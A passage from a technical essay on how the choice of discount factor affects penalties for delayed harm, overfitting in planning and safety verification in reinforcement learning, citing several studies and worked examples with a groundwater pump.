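The choice of γ hardly matters when the warning time is short compared with the effective horizon, but the penalty grows exponentially when the warning time is long.

The experiments cover only short warning times. Thomas and colleagues tested four simulated robots that had to move forward without falling over or, in one task, without touching the ground with their heads. They used γ = 0.99 and a learned model that predicted 10 steps ahead, since predicting 10 steps worked slightly better than predicting 5. Their method earned comparable rewards with far fewer violations than several methods that learn without such a model. Discounting reduces a penalty by less than 10% over 10 steps, so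 these results do not show how penalties perform against harm that comes hundreds of steps later. Predicting further ahead is also harder because the model's errors accumulate.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, reach a similar conclusion for a single penalty at the moment of failure. They prove that if failure occurs at most T steps after it becomes unavoidable, a large enough finite penalty makes every optimal policy avoid failure whenever it can, while still earning as much reward as any safe policy. The required penalty grows in proportion to 1/γ^T when T is large, and they warn that it can be extremely large for a short-sighted system. Penalties above the threshold do no harm in theory, but in practice very large ones can hinder exploration and cause numerical problems.

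Both results require the designer to know the longest warning time. Suppose a designer expects at most 100 steps and sets the penalty at 173 with γ = 0.99. If the tank takes 459 steps to burst, the penalty is worth only 1.7 when the system decides whether to fill it, so any gain above 1.7 makes filling the tank worthwhile.

A penalty is also a poor substitute for a positive risk budget. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which a safe action earns nothing and a risky one earns a reward but leads to failure. The permitted discounted risk is 0.01 and γ is 0.1, so the best compliant policy takes the risky action with probability 10%. The optimal policy always takes the risky action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability from 0 to 1 scores the same, so optimisation does not single out 10%. A penalty can therefore enforce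 a ban on groundwater contamination, but it cannot reliably keep the pump within a positive risk budget.

### Why practitioners keep γ low

Concern about late harm favors a γ as close to 1 as computers allow, but a lower γ often gives better policies when data are scarce. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) explain in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that a lower γ protects against overfitting, where a method learns accidental features of its data. They distinguish the discount factor used to evaluate a policy, which the problem fixes, from the one a planner uses to choose it. The planner works with a model estimated from data, but its policy has to perform well in the real environment.

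At γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters. If each state has a single action with the highest reward, only one policy can be optimal, whatever the transition probabilities. As γ rises, more policies can be optimal, depending on the transition probabilities, so errors in the estimated model have more chances to lead the planner to the wrong policy. For 10 states and 2 actions, Jiang and colleagues' result implies that at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be optimal when γ is high enough.

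They prove a limit on the resulting loss that has two parts. For rewards between 0 and 1, a success measure with discount factor γ_e and a planner with discount factor γ, the loss from planning with too short a horizon is at most

(γ_e − γ)/((1−γ_e)(1−γ))

The upper bound on the loss from model errors is proportional to 1/((1−γ)²√n), where n is the number of observations of each action in each state. It also grows slowly with the number of policies that can be optimal. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore increases this bound at least a hundredfold, and offsetting that would take at least 10,000 times as much data. The bounds on both kinds of loss are too loose to use for choosing γ. For example, with γ_e = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the bound on the loss from the short horizon alone is 90, and the largest possible loss is 100.

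Experiments support the general pattern. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions, and estimated each from 5 to 50 sequences of 10 random actions. They planned with different discount factors and evaluated the resulting policies at γ = 0.99. The best discount factor for planning was on average well below 0.99 and rose with more data.

*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) extends the argument to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Xu and colleagues tested two algorithms on four simulated grid tasks. The expert's discount factor was 0.99, but the learned policies matched the expert's actions in more states when the algorithms used a lower one. The best discount factor was high with very few examples, fell as the data increased, and then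 rose again. Xu and colleagues could find a good value by holding back a fifth of the examples and testing each candidate on them.

Incomplete information can also favour a short horizon. Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random MDPs with 10 states, then merged the states into fewer and fewer groups. The system could not tell apart states in the same group. The Blackwell discount factor tended to fall as the number of groups fell. They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, with different discount factors and amounts of sensor noise. The highest discount factor, 0.98, worked best without noise, but with moderate noise a lower one could do better. With heavy noise, the agents failed to learn the task at any discount factor.

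These are good reasons to plan with a low γ, but not to write a low γ into a safety specification. Jiang and colleagues vary the planner's discount factor but always measure success at γ_e. An engineer could likewise train a controller at γ = 0.9 and verify it at γ = 0.999 or on an undiscounted total. Many controllers trained this way might fail verification, because their training gave little weight to the late harm being checked.

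The experiments also provide little evidence about delayed or permanent harm. In Jiang and colleagues' random MDPs, every action can lead to five of the ten states, so the effect of a single choice fades within a few steps. Xu and colleagues assume the system can get from any state to any other. A short horizon loses little in such environments but would lose a great deal in a corridor with a burst at the end.

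Limited data also make verification harder at a high γ. Suppose a pump with a constant risk per step has run for 1,000 steps without contaminating the groundwater. With 95% confidence, its risk is at most about 0.3% per step. The discounted probability of failure is then at most 2.9% at γ = 0.9, 23% at γ = 0.99 and 75% at γ = 0.999. On this evidence, a designer with a limit of 5% could certify the pump at γ = 0.9 but not at the higher values.
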